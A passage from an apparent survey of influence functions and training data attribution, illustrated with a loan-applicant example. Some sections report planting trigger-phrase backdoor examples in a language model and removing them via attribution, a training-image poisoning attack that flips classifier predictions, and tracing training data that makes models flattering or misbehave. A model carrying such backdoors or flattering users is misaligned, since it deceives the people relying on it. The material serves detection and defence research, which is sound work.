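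They then reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test inputs as training continued. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a short period of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them. This is consistent with the PBRF, whose damping term also keeps the model close to its trained state.

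The time limit matters when correcting a wrong prediction. Koh and Liang's approach was to find the responsible training examples, fix them and retrain. Schioppa and colleagues instead take at most 50 further training steps on influential examples. In one version, they pick the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction and give them the label the test input should have had. In another, they train further on the 50 examples that most oppose the prediction. For BERT, both versions clearly beat relabelling random examples of the wrongly predicted class. For the ResNet, the relabelling version raised the success rate by only 2%, and the other did not work because only 54% of the opposing examples had the desired label. A successful correction of this kind shows that the examples can change the finished model's prediction, but not that the error would have been absent had the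 model never trained on them.

### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend a closer link to retraining. They start from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows how a small change in an example's weight would carry through each training step. For a single parameter with curvature $h$, and an example with gradient $g$ that loses a little weight, the response $r$ changes at each step roughly as

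$$r_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,r_t+\eta g$$

If $h$ is positive and the steps are small, $r$ converges to $g/h$, the gradient times the inverse curvature. This is the influence function for removing weight, derived here without assuming convexity. The recursion has the same form as the series Koh and Liang used to estimate the inverse Hessian, but its terms are the actual training steps.

The recursion also shows when the result fails. In a flat direction $h$ is zero, so $r$ keeps growing unless the example's gradient is zero there too. Where the loss curves downward, the factor $1-\eta h$ exceeds 1 and $r$ grows exponentially, which may be part of what Schioppa and colleagues observed. The theorem therefore assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, that training converges to a local minimum quickly enough, and that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions. Unrolled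 differentiation then converges to the influence function, plus a part that lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of training. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the outputs of interest. This test supports the theorem, but it compares the two methods only with each other and doesn't measure how well either one predicts the effect of retraining.

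Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of models that training might produce. They attribute the poor match between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining largely to noise, because removing one example changes this distribution much less than models vary from run to run. In their view, the scores could be accurate for the average over many runs without predicting the result of any single run.

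This definition also covers effects other than a change in the average. In a small artificial regression, the training example whose removal changed the distribution of predictions most was not the one whose removal moved the average most. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Similarly, a past borrower could leave the applicant's average at 82% while preventing wide swings around it, and his ordinary influence score would be small.

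### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also work with a distribution, but a local one around a single finished model. Models with lower training loss are more probable in it, and a penalty on distance keeps them close to the finished parameters. The Bayesian influence of a training example $z_i$ on the loss of a test input is

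$$\text{BIF}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big)$$

To estimate it, one adds noise to further training steps, records both losses at each step and checks whether they rise and fall together. If they do, the score is negative, which means the example is helpful, as it does for the ordinary score.

For one parameter, if both losses change linearly over the sampled range, their covariance is the product of the two gradients and the parameter's variance. The parameter varies little where the training loss curves sharply, so its variance takes the place of the inverse Hessian in the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues show that the distance penalty corresponds to damping, and that the classical score is the leading term of their score when the Hessian is invertible.

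The sampled losses also reflect bends in the loss surface that the Hessian does not capture. The sampling method works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC, the approximation from the last section, leaves out attention and normalization layers. In retraining experiments, sampling matched the best classical methods, but it has its own errors. It may not explore the distribution properly, and nobody has a principled way to choose how widely the samples should spread, a choice that, like damping, is part of the score's definition.

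### What rescaling repairs

The correction for leverage, which Rubinstein and Hopkins call rescaled influence functions, addresses a narrower problem. It predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the corrected effects of removing each example alone. In the income model at its minimum of 40, removing the top earner causes a fall of 10. The ordinary estimate is 8, and the rescaled estimate is 10. If the person earning 40 thousand is also removed, the true fall is 13.3, but the two estimates don't change. The rescaled estimate is now too small because each corrected effect accounts only for that example's own contribution to the curvature.

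Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding up the effects works well when examples overlap little, as they tend to in high dimensions. Near-duplicates violate this condition. The logistic regressions in their paper mostly used features that an existing network had computed. Rescaling can therefore improve an estimate of what happens if the lender refits only the final layer. It doesn't account for a different starting point or for the features that the network might have learned without the example.

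### Different questions and inaccurate answers

Two attribution methods can rank the same borrowers differently because one is inaccurate or because they measure different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by defining influence through three choices: the *behaviour* to measure, such as the loss or a logit; the *intervention* on the training example, such as removal or extra weight; and the *training process* that turns the intervention into a changed model. Methods that make different choices have a specification mismatch. Approximation error is the difference between an estimate and the exact result for the same three choices.

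To isolate specification mismatch, Li and colleagues used a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and computed the effects without the usual shortcuts wherever possible. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice that varies | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
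| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and very small extra weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and large extra weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The soft margin compares the true class with all the other classes together. It always falls when the loss rises, so ordering the changed models by soft margin or by loss gives the same list. The hard margin compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class, and the logit doesn't take the other classes into account. In the lender's model, which has two classes, the soft and hard margins would be the same. Loss and logit would still differ, and the choice between them can also affect the signs of scores.

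The last row of the table shows the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian, which researchers often do to save computation. Even in a convex model, this produced an almost unrelated ranking. The top 5% of each list had 38% of their examples in common, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the lists agreed more at the top than the overall figure suggests. In a small convolutional network, the results for behaviour and training process were similar, but even removal and extra weight gave almost unrelated rankings.

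When Li and colleagues held all three choices fixed, the approximations became less accurate as the change to the model grew. For single training steps, the approximation of the logit did not lose accuracy, because the logit is linear in this model's parameters.

The choice of behaviour also affects which corrupted training examples the scores find. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin found the corrupted answers with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores based on the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss was better for finding corrupted explanations. They also planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn with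 the answer logit ranked these examples highly. Removing the top 10% of the ranking and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%, the same as removing all the planted examples.

This successful removal is consistent with the poor results for single examples. The 500 examples were planted for one purpose and caused a behaviour that the other data did not support. An ordinary prediction may depend on thousands of examples, and if any one of them were removed, the rest could make up for it.

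### Explaining a concept instead of an output

For a language model, the loss on one response can be the wrong behaviour to explain. A developer who asks why a model flatters its users does not care about the exact words of one flattering reply. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that influential examples often share vocabulary with the test input rather than meaning. It replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a concept's activation. The concept is a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and its activation is the dot product of $v$ with the activations on the test input. The inverse Hessian and the training gradient stay in the formula.

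Kowal and colleagues tested this on datasets in which half the examples contained flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on narrow flaws of this kind can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its responses were. Concept influence worked best on all four datasets. The result depends on having a direction that represents the trait and on the accuracy of the ratings.

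A much faster version scores each training example by the dot product of its activations with $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, and often worked about as well for filtering. But this formula doesn't include the test input, so each training example gets the same score for every test input. The scores can help a developer clean a dataset but cannot explain why the model treated two individuals differently.

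### Which "what if" does a score answer?

If the lender shows the refused applicant a list of influential borrowers, its meaning depends on the method that produced it:

| Method | What if ... |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | the lender had trained from scratch without this borrower? |
| Influence function with damping, in a network | the finished model unlearned this borrower a little, while keeping its parameters and other predictions close? |
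| Product of gradients, without the Hessian | the finished model took one more training step on this borrower? |
| Distributional influence | the lender trained many times without this borrower and compared the range of results? |
| Bayesian influence | this borrower counted slightly more, averaged over models close to the finished one? |
| Rescaled influence | the lender refitted a simple model without this borrower, on unchanged features? |

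The applicant would probably read such a list as an answer to the question in the top row. If the scores come from a damped influence function, the lender can say that the finished model's estimate for her is sensitive to these borrowers, but not that she would have received the loan without their records. To support that second claim, the lender would have to retrain the model without those records, several times if training is random, and check whether her probability passes the 90% threshold. It would also need to report how much damping it used and whether the scores refer to her loss, a logit or the gap between the logits, since a different choice could put other borrowers at the top of the list.

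## From training examples to individual features

An influence function can also estimate how the model's loss on the refused applicant would have changed if one entry in a borrower's record had been slightly different during training. This gives a signed score for each feature of each training example. The scores help show which entries on the borrowers' forms connect them to the applicant, which a list of influential borrowers doesn't show.

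### Changing one feature of a training example

Koh and Liang derive these scores from the formula for changing an example's weight. Let $z=(x,y)$ be the training example and $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$ a copy with slightly different features and the same label. They move a small weight $\epsilon$ from the original to the copy:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_\delta,\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)\right\}$$

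The copy gains weight and the original loses it, so the response of the parameters is the difference between two responses of the kind derived earlier:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\right)$$

Moving the example's whole weight, $\epsilon=1/n$, replaces the original with the copy. If $\delta$ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $\nabla_x\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$. This matrix has a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, and its entries are the rates at which the example's gradient changes with its features. The chain rule then gives the effect on the test loss:

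$$-\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The result is a list with one number per feature. A positive number means that raising the feature in the training example would raise the test loss. Koh and Liang omit the factor $1/n$ when they derive the formula but include it when they explain how to compute it. The factor is the same for every feature and example, so omitting it doesn't change the signs or the ranking, but we need it to predict the size of an effect.

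In the three-point example, the gradient of a training point is $(\theta x-y)x$, and its rate of change with $x$ is $2\theta x-y$. For the point (3, 0) this is 2.14, so the score for its single feature is

$$-\tfrac13\times(-2.57)\times\tfrac{3}{14}\times 2.14=+0.39$$

Raising $x$ by 0.1 should therefore add 0.039 to the test loss. Refitting the line with (3.1, 0) in place of (3, 0) lowers the slope from 0.357 to 0.342 and adds 0.039, as predicted. Half of the 2.14 comes from the line missing the point by more as $x$ grows, and the other half from the same miss affecting the slope more when the point is further out. The label can also have a score, which is −0.55 for (3, 0). Raising the label by 0.1 should therefore lower the test loss by 0.055, and refitting lowers it by 0.054.

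The score is less reliable for large changes. When $x$ falls from 3 to 0, it predicts a drop of 1.18 in the test loss, which is only 0.83 before the change. The earlier expression, which compares the gradients of the original and the copy, predicts a drop of 0.59. The actual drop is 0.83, because a point at (0, 0) has no effect on the slope and the line then passes through the test point. Koh and Liang note that comparing two gradients doesn't require a small $\delta$, which makes this version suitable for words and categories, since they can't be changed by small amounts.

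### A feature's effect and its share

A prediction can come from a feature of a training example even though raising that feature's value would lower the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) analyses a linear regression with two features and a penalty on large parameters, where the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$ and only one training example has a non-zero second feature. If the training examples are (3, 0) with label 3 and (0, 2) with label 2, and the penalty is 1, the fitted model is $0.9x_1+0.8x_2$, which predicts 2.4 for the test input (0, 3).

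Bacha and George split such a prediction into one share per feature of each training example. Here the second feature of (0, 2) has a share of 2.4, and every other share is zero. This is sensible because the model could have learned about $x_2$ only from that example.

The derivative gives different scores. If we raise the second feature of (0, 2) to 2.1 and leave the label at 2, the prediction falls by 0.07, because a smaller multiplier now fits the same label. If we raise the first feature from 0 to 0.1, the prediction falls by 0.11, even though that feature's share is zero. Shares differ from derivatives in the same way that gradient times input differs from the plain gradient. A feature score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which of the two it is.

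### Four children among 20,000 patients

Koh and Liang tested their feature scores on a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each described by 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmitted children out of four. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

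The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the "child" feature. Koh and Liang then picked one misclassified child at random and computed every training patient's influence on that child's prediction. The influences of the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as those of the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children had a harmful influence on the prediction, and the fourth had a helpful one. Based on the feature scores, the "child" feature contributed significantly to the influence of these four patients.

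Both results occurred because only four patients had the feature, so those patients largely determined its coefficient. A coefficient shows how much a feature affects a prediction when it is present, but not how many training examples had that feature.

This was a favourable test. The model was a logistic regression, for which the derivation usually holds, rather than a neural network. Koh and Liang had also planted the fault, so they knew where to look.

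"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested the scores more severely by using them to attack an image classifier. The classifier told dogs from fish, and only its top layer was trained. The attack changed the pixels of a training image step by step in the direction that the scores indicated, retraining the model after each step. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Changing ten was enough for all but one. A person could not see the changes. The scores correctly identified pixels that strongly affected the predictions, but their pattern would not have meant anything to a reader, so an accurate feature score is not necessarily a useful explanation.

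### Words inside training texts

Most training texts are long, so a reader who is given one as an explanation has to guess which part of it mattered. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed training-feature attribution, which scores the features inside a training example, here its tokens (words or pieces of words), by how much they contribute to its influence. One version takes the derivative of the influence score with respect to the tokens, as Koh and Liang do. Pezeshkpour and colleagues wanted to find artifacts, which are correlations that exist in the training data but not in the task itself.

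Their first case was an artifact in IMDB film reviews. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", so a model can learn to predict from the rating instead of the rest of the text. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Replacing the rating with its opposite (for example, changing a 1 to a 9) flipped 34% of the predictions. For each test review, they then took the most and least influential 10% of training reviews, extracted the top-scoring token from each, and checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five most frequent tokens.

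The second case concerned inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer yes when the two sentences share words. The HANS dataset contains pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second often does not follow. Scores on the test input can't reveal the shortcut because all the words overlap. Only some words overlap in the training pairs, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring training token appeared in both sentences.

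| Method | Where it looks | Ratings found | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | – | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | Test input | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients | Test input | 78% | – |
| Relative influence, all tokens equal | Training examples | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence + gradient | Tokens in training examples | 98% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | Tokens in training examples | 78% | 39.5% |
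| Relative influence + word classifier | Tokens in training examples | 48% | – |
| Similarity + gradient | Tokens in training examples | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | Tokens in training examples | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity + word classifier | Tokens in training examples | 99% | – |

Relative influence is the variant of influence functions from *RelatIF*, computed here only for the model's last layer to save time. The similarity method picks the training texts closest to the test text and does not estimate any effect of training. The word classifier learns which words distinguish the highest-ranked training texts from the lowest-ranked ones.

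The best combinations found the ratings more often than any method that used only the test input, but the results ranged from 48% to 99% depending on the pairing. For overlap, adding token scores improved influence only slightly, and similarity did about twice as well. The table is good evidence for looking at features inside training examples, but weaker evidence that influence functions are the best way to choose those examples.

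Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found artifacts that nobody had reported. In a dataset of toxic tweets, reading the influential examples in full had revealed nothing, but training-feature attribution highlighted tokens such as "@", "!" and "white". Hiding "white" in test tweets flipped 33% of predictions and hiding "!" flipped 8%, compared with 2% for a random token. Hiding tokens tests the model directly, so it doesn't rely on the attribution being right.

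They then planted artifacts in film reviews, such as a neutral adjective inserted into every positive review, and asked nine graduate students to find the artifacts. Each student used three methods, one per type of artifact, and saw ten misclassified reviews with each method.

| Explanation shown | Artifacts identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
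| Scores on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Scores inside training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up. Students did best with training-feature attribution, but the gap between 32% and 47% is uncertain because there were only nine participants. They also worked longer and tried more inputs with that method. Outside a study, a developer would first need test inputs on which the artifact causes errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this requirement the biggest caveat to their approach.

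A phrase can be a more natural unit than a token. In *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) masked a phrase in a training text and compared the gradients of the masked and original versions, following Koh and Liang's formula for a change of any size. If masking the phrase would raise the test loss, the phrase was helpful. They also scored pairs of phrases, one from the training text and one from the test input. In restaurant reviews, for example, this can link a remark about slow service to a remark about service in a training review, rather than to the whole review. On 200 test inputs from each of two datasets, scoring pairs made the top training phrases more similar in meaning to the test phrase, and so more relevant to a reader. However, when the researchers removed the top-ranked training texts and retrained, no method consistently caused the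 largest loss of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that phrase scores identified the training data with the most effect.

### Regions inside training images

Bacha and George apply the idea to images. They score a training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient. A positive score means the training image is helpful. They then map how the score changes with each pixel of the training image, and average the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies because a single map is grainy. They chose the cosine partly because influence functions tended to return unusual, high-loss images (see the section on repeated training examples). The cosine leaves out the Hessian, so it describes the effect of one more training step.

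One demonstration used a training image that showed both a person and a dog. When the test image was of a person, the map of the training image highlighted the person, and when it was of a dog, the map highlighted the dog. Another training image, of a cat and a person, gave the same result. The same training example can thus matter for different reasons in different predictions, which a single score per example can't express. But the test images had different labels, so the demonstration doesn't show whether two test images of dogs would produce different maps. Answering that requires testing for variation between individuals with the same label.

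Training-feature attribution can also show a cause of a prediction that is missing from the test input. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep and fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified test sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard feature attribution method, highlighted the sheep in such a test image, which did not reveal that the network relied on the square. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and its training-feature attribution map highlighted the square.

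They tested the maps quantitatively on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For 50 test images, they took the 20 most helpful images from a pool that the network had not trained on. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, trained for one step on the result and measured the change in test loss. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The gap shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%.

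So the maps find pixels that matter for the next training step. Bacha and George describe this as retraining, but a single step on new images can't show what the network learned from its original training images. The whole image lowered the loss by 0.22, more than any selection of pixels, so the highlighted region does not account for the image's full effect.

### Token-wise influence in language models

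For large language models, a simpler method avoids the derivative with respect to the features. A training text's gradient is a sum with one term for each position in the text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses this to split the text's influence into contributions from single tokens:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})\approx\sum_{t}q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r_t$$

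Here $q$ is the negative gradient for the test input, $G$ is an approximation to the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $\lambda$ is the damping and $r_t$ is the term of the training gradient from position $t$. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, confirms that for EK-FAC and two related methods, the token scores add up to the score of the whole text. It does not claim this for every method in the library.

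A token's score $r_t$ depends on the rest of the text as well as on the token itself, so it does not measure the effect of deleting that token. The activations at a position carry information from earlier tokens, and the gradients there carry information from later ones. If a model gathers a sentence's meaning at the full stop, that token could receive a high score even though removing it would change little. The highlight also falls one token before the one whose prediction was influential. In the phrase "President George Washington", "President" is highlighted when the influential step was learning to predict "George". The paper adds that the signs of individual tokens' scores are hard to interpret and that its researchers learned little from them.

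They also tried a score that is closer to the effect of deletion. They erased a token that the model has to predict by removing its term from the loss, and a token that the model reads by setting its internal representation to zero, though they did not find the latter fully satisfying. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under two updated versions of the model, so the scores can show where in a text the influence lies but not whether a token helped or harmed.

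### Concepts instead of tokens

In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan object to token-wise influence more generally, because neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated and one token's score includes part of the effect of the others. They attach a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the model. This small network rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Their formula replaces the input features in Koh and Liang's with these internal features and multiplies each derivative by the feature's activation, so inactive features score zero. The tokens that activate a high-scoring feature serve as the explanation.

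In a model with about a billion parameters, 84% of the pairs of autoencoder features were nearly uncorrelated, compared with 65% for text embeddings and 2% for the layer's original activations. Using autoencoder features therefore reduces the problem of correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extended the method to models that take both images and text. They trained the autoencoder so that each feature covers a compact region of the image and matches the phrase that describes it. For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the influential training examples also showed medicines, and they influenced the prediction through features for medicine, bottles and the wooden surface under the object. A list of whole training images would not have shown that the surface contributed.

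To check whether the features mattered, Yao and colleagues removed the 256 highest-scoring ones while the model answered questions about images. In one model this changed 38% of the answers, compared with 8% when they removed the most active features instead. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. These tests show that the model uses the features when it makes predictions, but not that it learned them from the training examples on the list. Showing that would require retraining without those examples or with changed versions of them, which both papers leave to future work.

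Yao and colleagues also deleted the image from the test input and recomputed the scores. The ranking of internal features stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80 across six combinations of model and dataset. The ranking of training examples was largely reversed, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56. Yao and colleagues conclude that the image mainly changes which training examples support a prediction, while the concepts involved are more stable. If this is right, two explanations can include very different training examples but much the same concepts.

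### Features of the test input

"Influence" also appears in the names of methods that involve no training examples. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure how strongly a finished network's output depends on its input features or its neurons. The user makes two choices. The *quantity of interest* is the output to explain, such as the score for "sports car" or the difference between the scores for "sports car" and "convertible". The *distribution of interest* is the set of inputs that the explanation covers, which can be one image, all images of a class or the whole dataset. The influence of neuron $j$ is the average derivative over that distribution:

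$$\chi_j(f,P)=\int\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx$$

The network $f$ is split at some layer into a first part $h$, which computes the neurons' activations, and a second part $g$, which computes the quantity of interest from them. $P$ is the distribution, and $z_j$ here is an activation, not a training example. Splitting the network before its first layer gives the influence of the input features.

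We can apply the measure to the lender's model with the probability of "repay" as the quantity of interest. The derivative with respect to income is 0.075 per 10,000 for the applicant at 82% and 0.125 per 10,000 for another applicant at 50%. If the distribution of interest contains just these two people, the influence of income is the average, 0.10, which doesn't exactly match either applicant's derivative.

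An explanation depends on which quantity it explains. When Leino and colleagues explained the score for "sports car", the most influential neurons responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which most cars have. When they explained the difference between that score and the score for "convertible", the most influential neuron responded to the hard top, which distinguishes the two classes.

The choice of distribution determines whether the explanation is about an individual or a group. Leino and colleagues ranked neurons by their average influence over a class and kept only the top ones to build small classifiers for single classes. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images, the small classifier 71%, and one built from the most active neurons 21%. A few neurons can therefore capture much of what a network has learned about a class. But this ranking is the same for every chainsaw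 image, so it cannot explain why the network recognised one and missed another.

These results don't show where the network learned to look for a hard top. For the applicant, too, the two kinds of feature score lead to different actions. The score for her own income predicts that the unchanged model would give her a higher probability if she earned more, and an extra 10,000 does raise it from 82% to 88%. The score for a past borrower's income predicts what would happen if the lender corrected his record and retrained the model. That score would help her if she had reason to think his record was wrong.

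## What a positive or negative score says about a class

If the lender shows the applicant a report with "+0.4" beside a past borrower, or beside her own income, she will probably take it as a point in favour of "repay". A minus sign looks like a point against. Call this reading class sentiment, which has nothing to do with classifying film reviews by sentiment. It is correct only if all of the following hold:

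- A plus sign means help and not harm.
- The score measures help for the class that the reader has in mind.
- A training example that helps a class belongs to that class.
- A feature's score describes the value the feature has now, not the effect of raising it.
- Whatever raises a class's logit also makes the class more probable.

Each of these can be false even when the score itself is exact.

### Plus for harm, plus for help

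Koh and Liang define the score so that harmful examples get a positive value. To show the most helpful images, they negate the score and pick the largest values. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) includes the minus sign in the definition, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing training examples as explanations, uses the same convention. For Li and colleagues, a positive score means that the change to the training data increases whatever quantity they measure. If they remove an example that supports a logit and measure that logit, the example gets a negative score.

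| What the score tracks | Change to the training example | A plus means |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a label | More weight | Harmful |
| Loss on a label | Less weight or removal | Helpful |
| Probability of that label | More weight | Helpful |
| Probability of that label | Less weight or removal | Harmful |

Switching from loss to probability reverses the sign, and so does switching from extra weight to removal. Switching both leaves it unchanged.

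### Which label is the loss for?

"Helpful" means helpful for one particular label, which can be the true one or the one the model predicted. Nematov and colleagues prove that, in a two-class model, changing the test input's label reverses the sign of every influence score and scales all the scores by the same factor. For the applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, replacing "repay" with "default" multiplies each score by −0.82/0.18, or about −4.6, so the most helpful borrower becomes the most harmful.

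When a two-class model makes a mistake, the loss on the true label and the loss on the predicted label give each training example influence scores with opposite signs. In the hospital model, the three readmitted children came out as harmful because Koh and Liang used the true label, even though those children supported the prediction the model made.

Han and colleagues use the predicted label because they want to know why the model made its prediction. Nematov and colleagues define a label as the actual class but describe a positive score as supporting the prediction. These descriptions agree only when the prediction is correct. Their discussion of wrong predictions makes sense only if the label is the predicted class.

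The refused applicant has no true label, since the lender will never learn whether she would have repaid. The lender has to use a predicted label, which is "repay" because the model gives her an 82% chance of repaying. But the lender requires 90%, so it refused her. The borrowers who "support the prediction" therefore brought her closer to getting the loan, and those who "oppose" it are the ones she would need to contest. Listing the first group as the reasons for the refusal gets the signs backwards.

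### Helpful examples from the other class

Training examples often behave as class sentiment suggests. Bacha and George observe that when a model mistakes an image of class A for class B, the harmful examples often carry the label B. Koh and Liang found the same pattern in a support vector machine that compared images of dogs and fish by their raw pixels. For a test image of a fish, nearby fish were mostly helpful and dogs were mostly harmful.

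They then explained the prediction for the same test image with a neural network whose top layer they had trained on the same data. Training images of both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful. Some of the images that helped most in recognising the fish were dogs, and the model represented them very differently from the fish. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, they showed a training image of a 7 that was harmful for a test image of a 7, and many other harmful images also shared the test image's label.

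These cases disappear without the inverse Hessian. Pixel values are never negative, so the product of two images' pixels can't be negative, and the sign depends only on whether the labels match. Every 7 would be scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. Researchers leave out the inverse Hessian to save computation, but in a model like this, doing so makes class sentiment look more reliable than it is.

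A training example from a class can lower the predicted probability of that class for another input. Suppose that of 100 borrowers, 50 own a house, 50 have savings and 40 have both, and that the model currently gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. One borrower with savings but no house repaid. Giving this borrower more weight in training raises the multiplier for savings. The model would then overestimate the chance of repayment for the 40 borrowers who have both, so training lowers the multiplier for owning a house by 0.8 for every 1.0 that the savings multiplier rises. This lowers the predicted chance of repayment for an applicant with a house but no savings.

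Nematov and colleagues sort training examples by both their sign and their label, which gives four kinds. *Support* is helpful with the same label as the test input, and *support by contrast* is helpful with a different label. *Oppose* is harmful with a different label, and *oppose by contrast* is harmful with the same label. For the applicant with a house but no savings and the label "repay", all four kinds occur among the borrowers who have only one of the two assets:

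| Past borrower | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| House, no savings | Support | Oppose |
| Savings, no house | Oppose by contrast | Support by contrast |

AIDE displays different kinds depending on what the user wants to know. It displays support and support by contrast for a prediction that looks correct, support and oppose for an ambiguous one, and all four for a wrong one. In one example, the model misclassified a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared both in the training images that supported "dog" and in those that opposed it. Their absence from the support-by-contrast images suggested that the model was using people as a sign of a dog. The researchers then found other photographs of fish with people that the model had misclassified. A user who saw only the supporting images would have had less reason to suspect the people, since those images also contained dogs.

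Nematov and colleagues also planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages, such as that messages in French are usually spam. They explained test messages that matched a rule and counted how many of the training examples chosen as explanations were relevant to it. Across three rules, 88% to 99% of the supporting examples followed the rule and 80% to 90% of the opposing examples broke it. For ordinary influence functions, the ranges were 52% to 93% and 74% to 91%. Signs were fairly dependable in this test, but it covered only supporting and opposing examples, where sign and label agree.

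AIDE's descriptions of the four kinds go beyond what the scores measure. It describes support by contrast as "If the input looked more like these, you would get the opposite outcome". An influence score estimates the effect of changing the training data, so it can't establish what would happen if the input changed. AIDE also gives similarity to the test input four times the weight of influence when it makes its final selection of training examples. That makes the description more plausible, but it would tend to exclude examples such as the dogs that helped with the fish. In a study with 33 participants, all of them said that contrast improved their understanding, and between 60% and 81% said so of each kind other than support, depending on their expertise and the case. These are the participants' own impressions, and the study didn't compare AIDE with another method. AIDE has also been limited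 to two classes, so "a different label" can only mean the other class.

### A positive gradient and a negative contribution

Feature scores raise a different problem because a feature's gradient and its contribution can have opposite signs. Suppose a linear model uses standardised income, the number of standard deviations by which an income differs from the average. The weight is +0.5, and an applicant who earns far less than most has a value of −2. The gradient equals the weight, so a higher income would raise her logit for "repay". The contribution is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so her present income lowers the logit by 1 compared with an average income.

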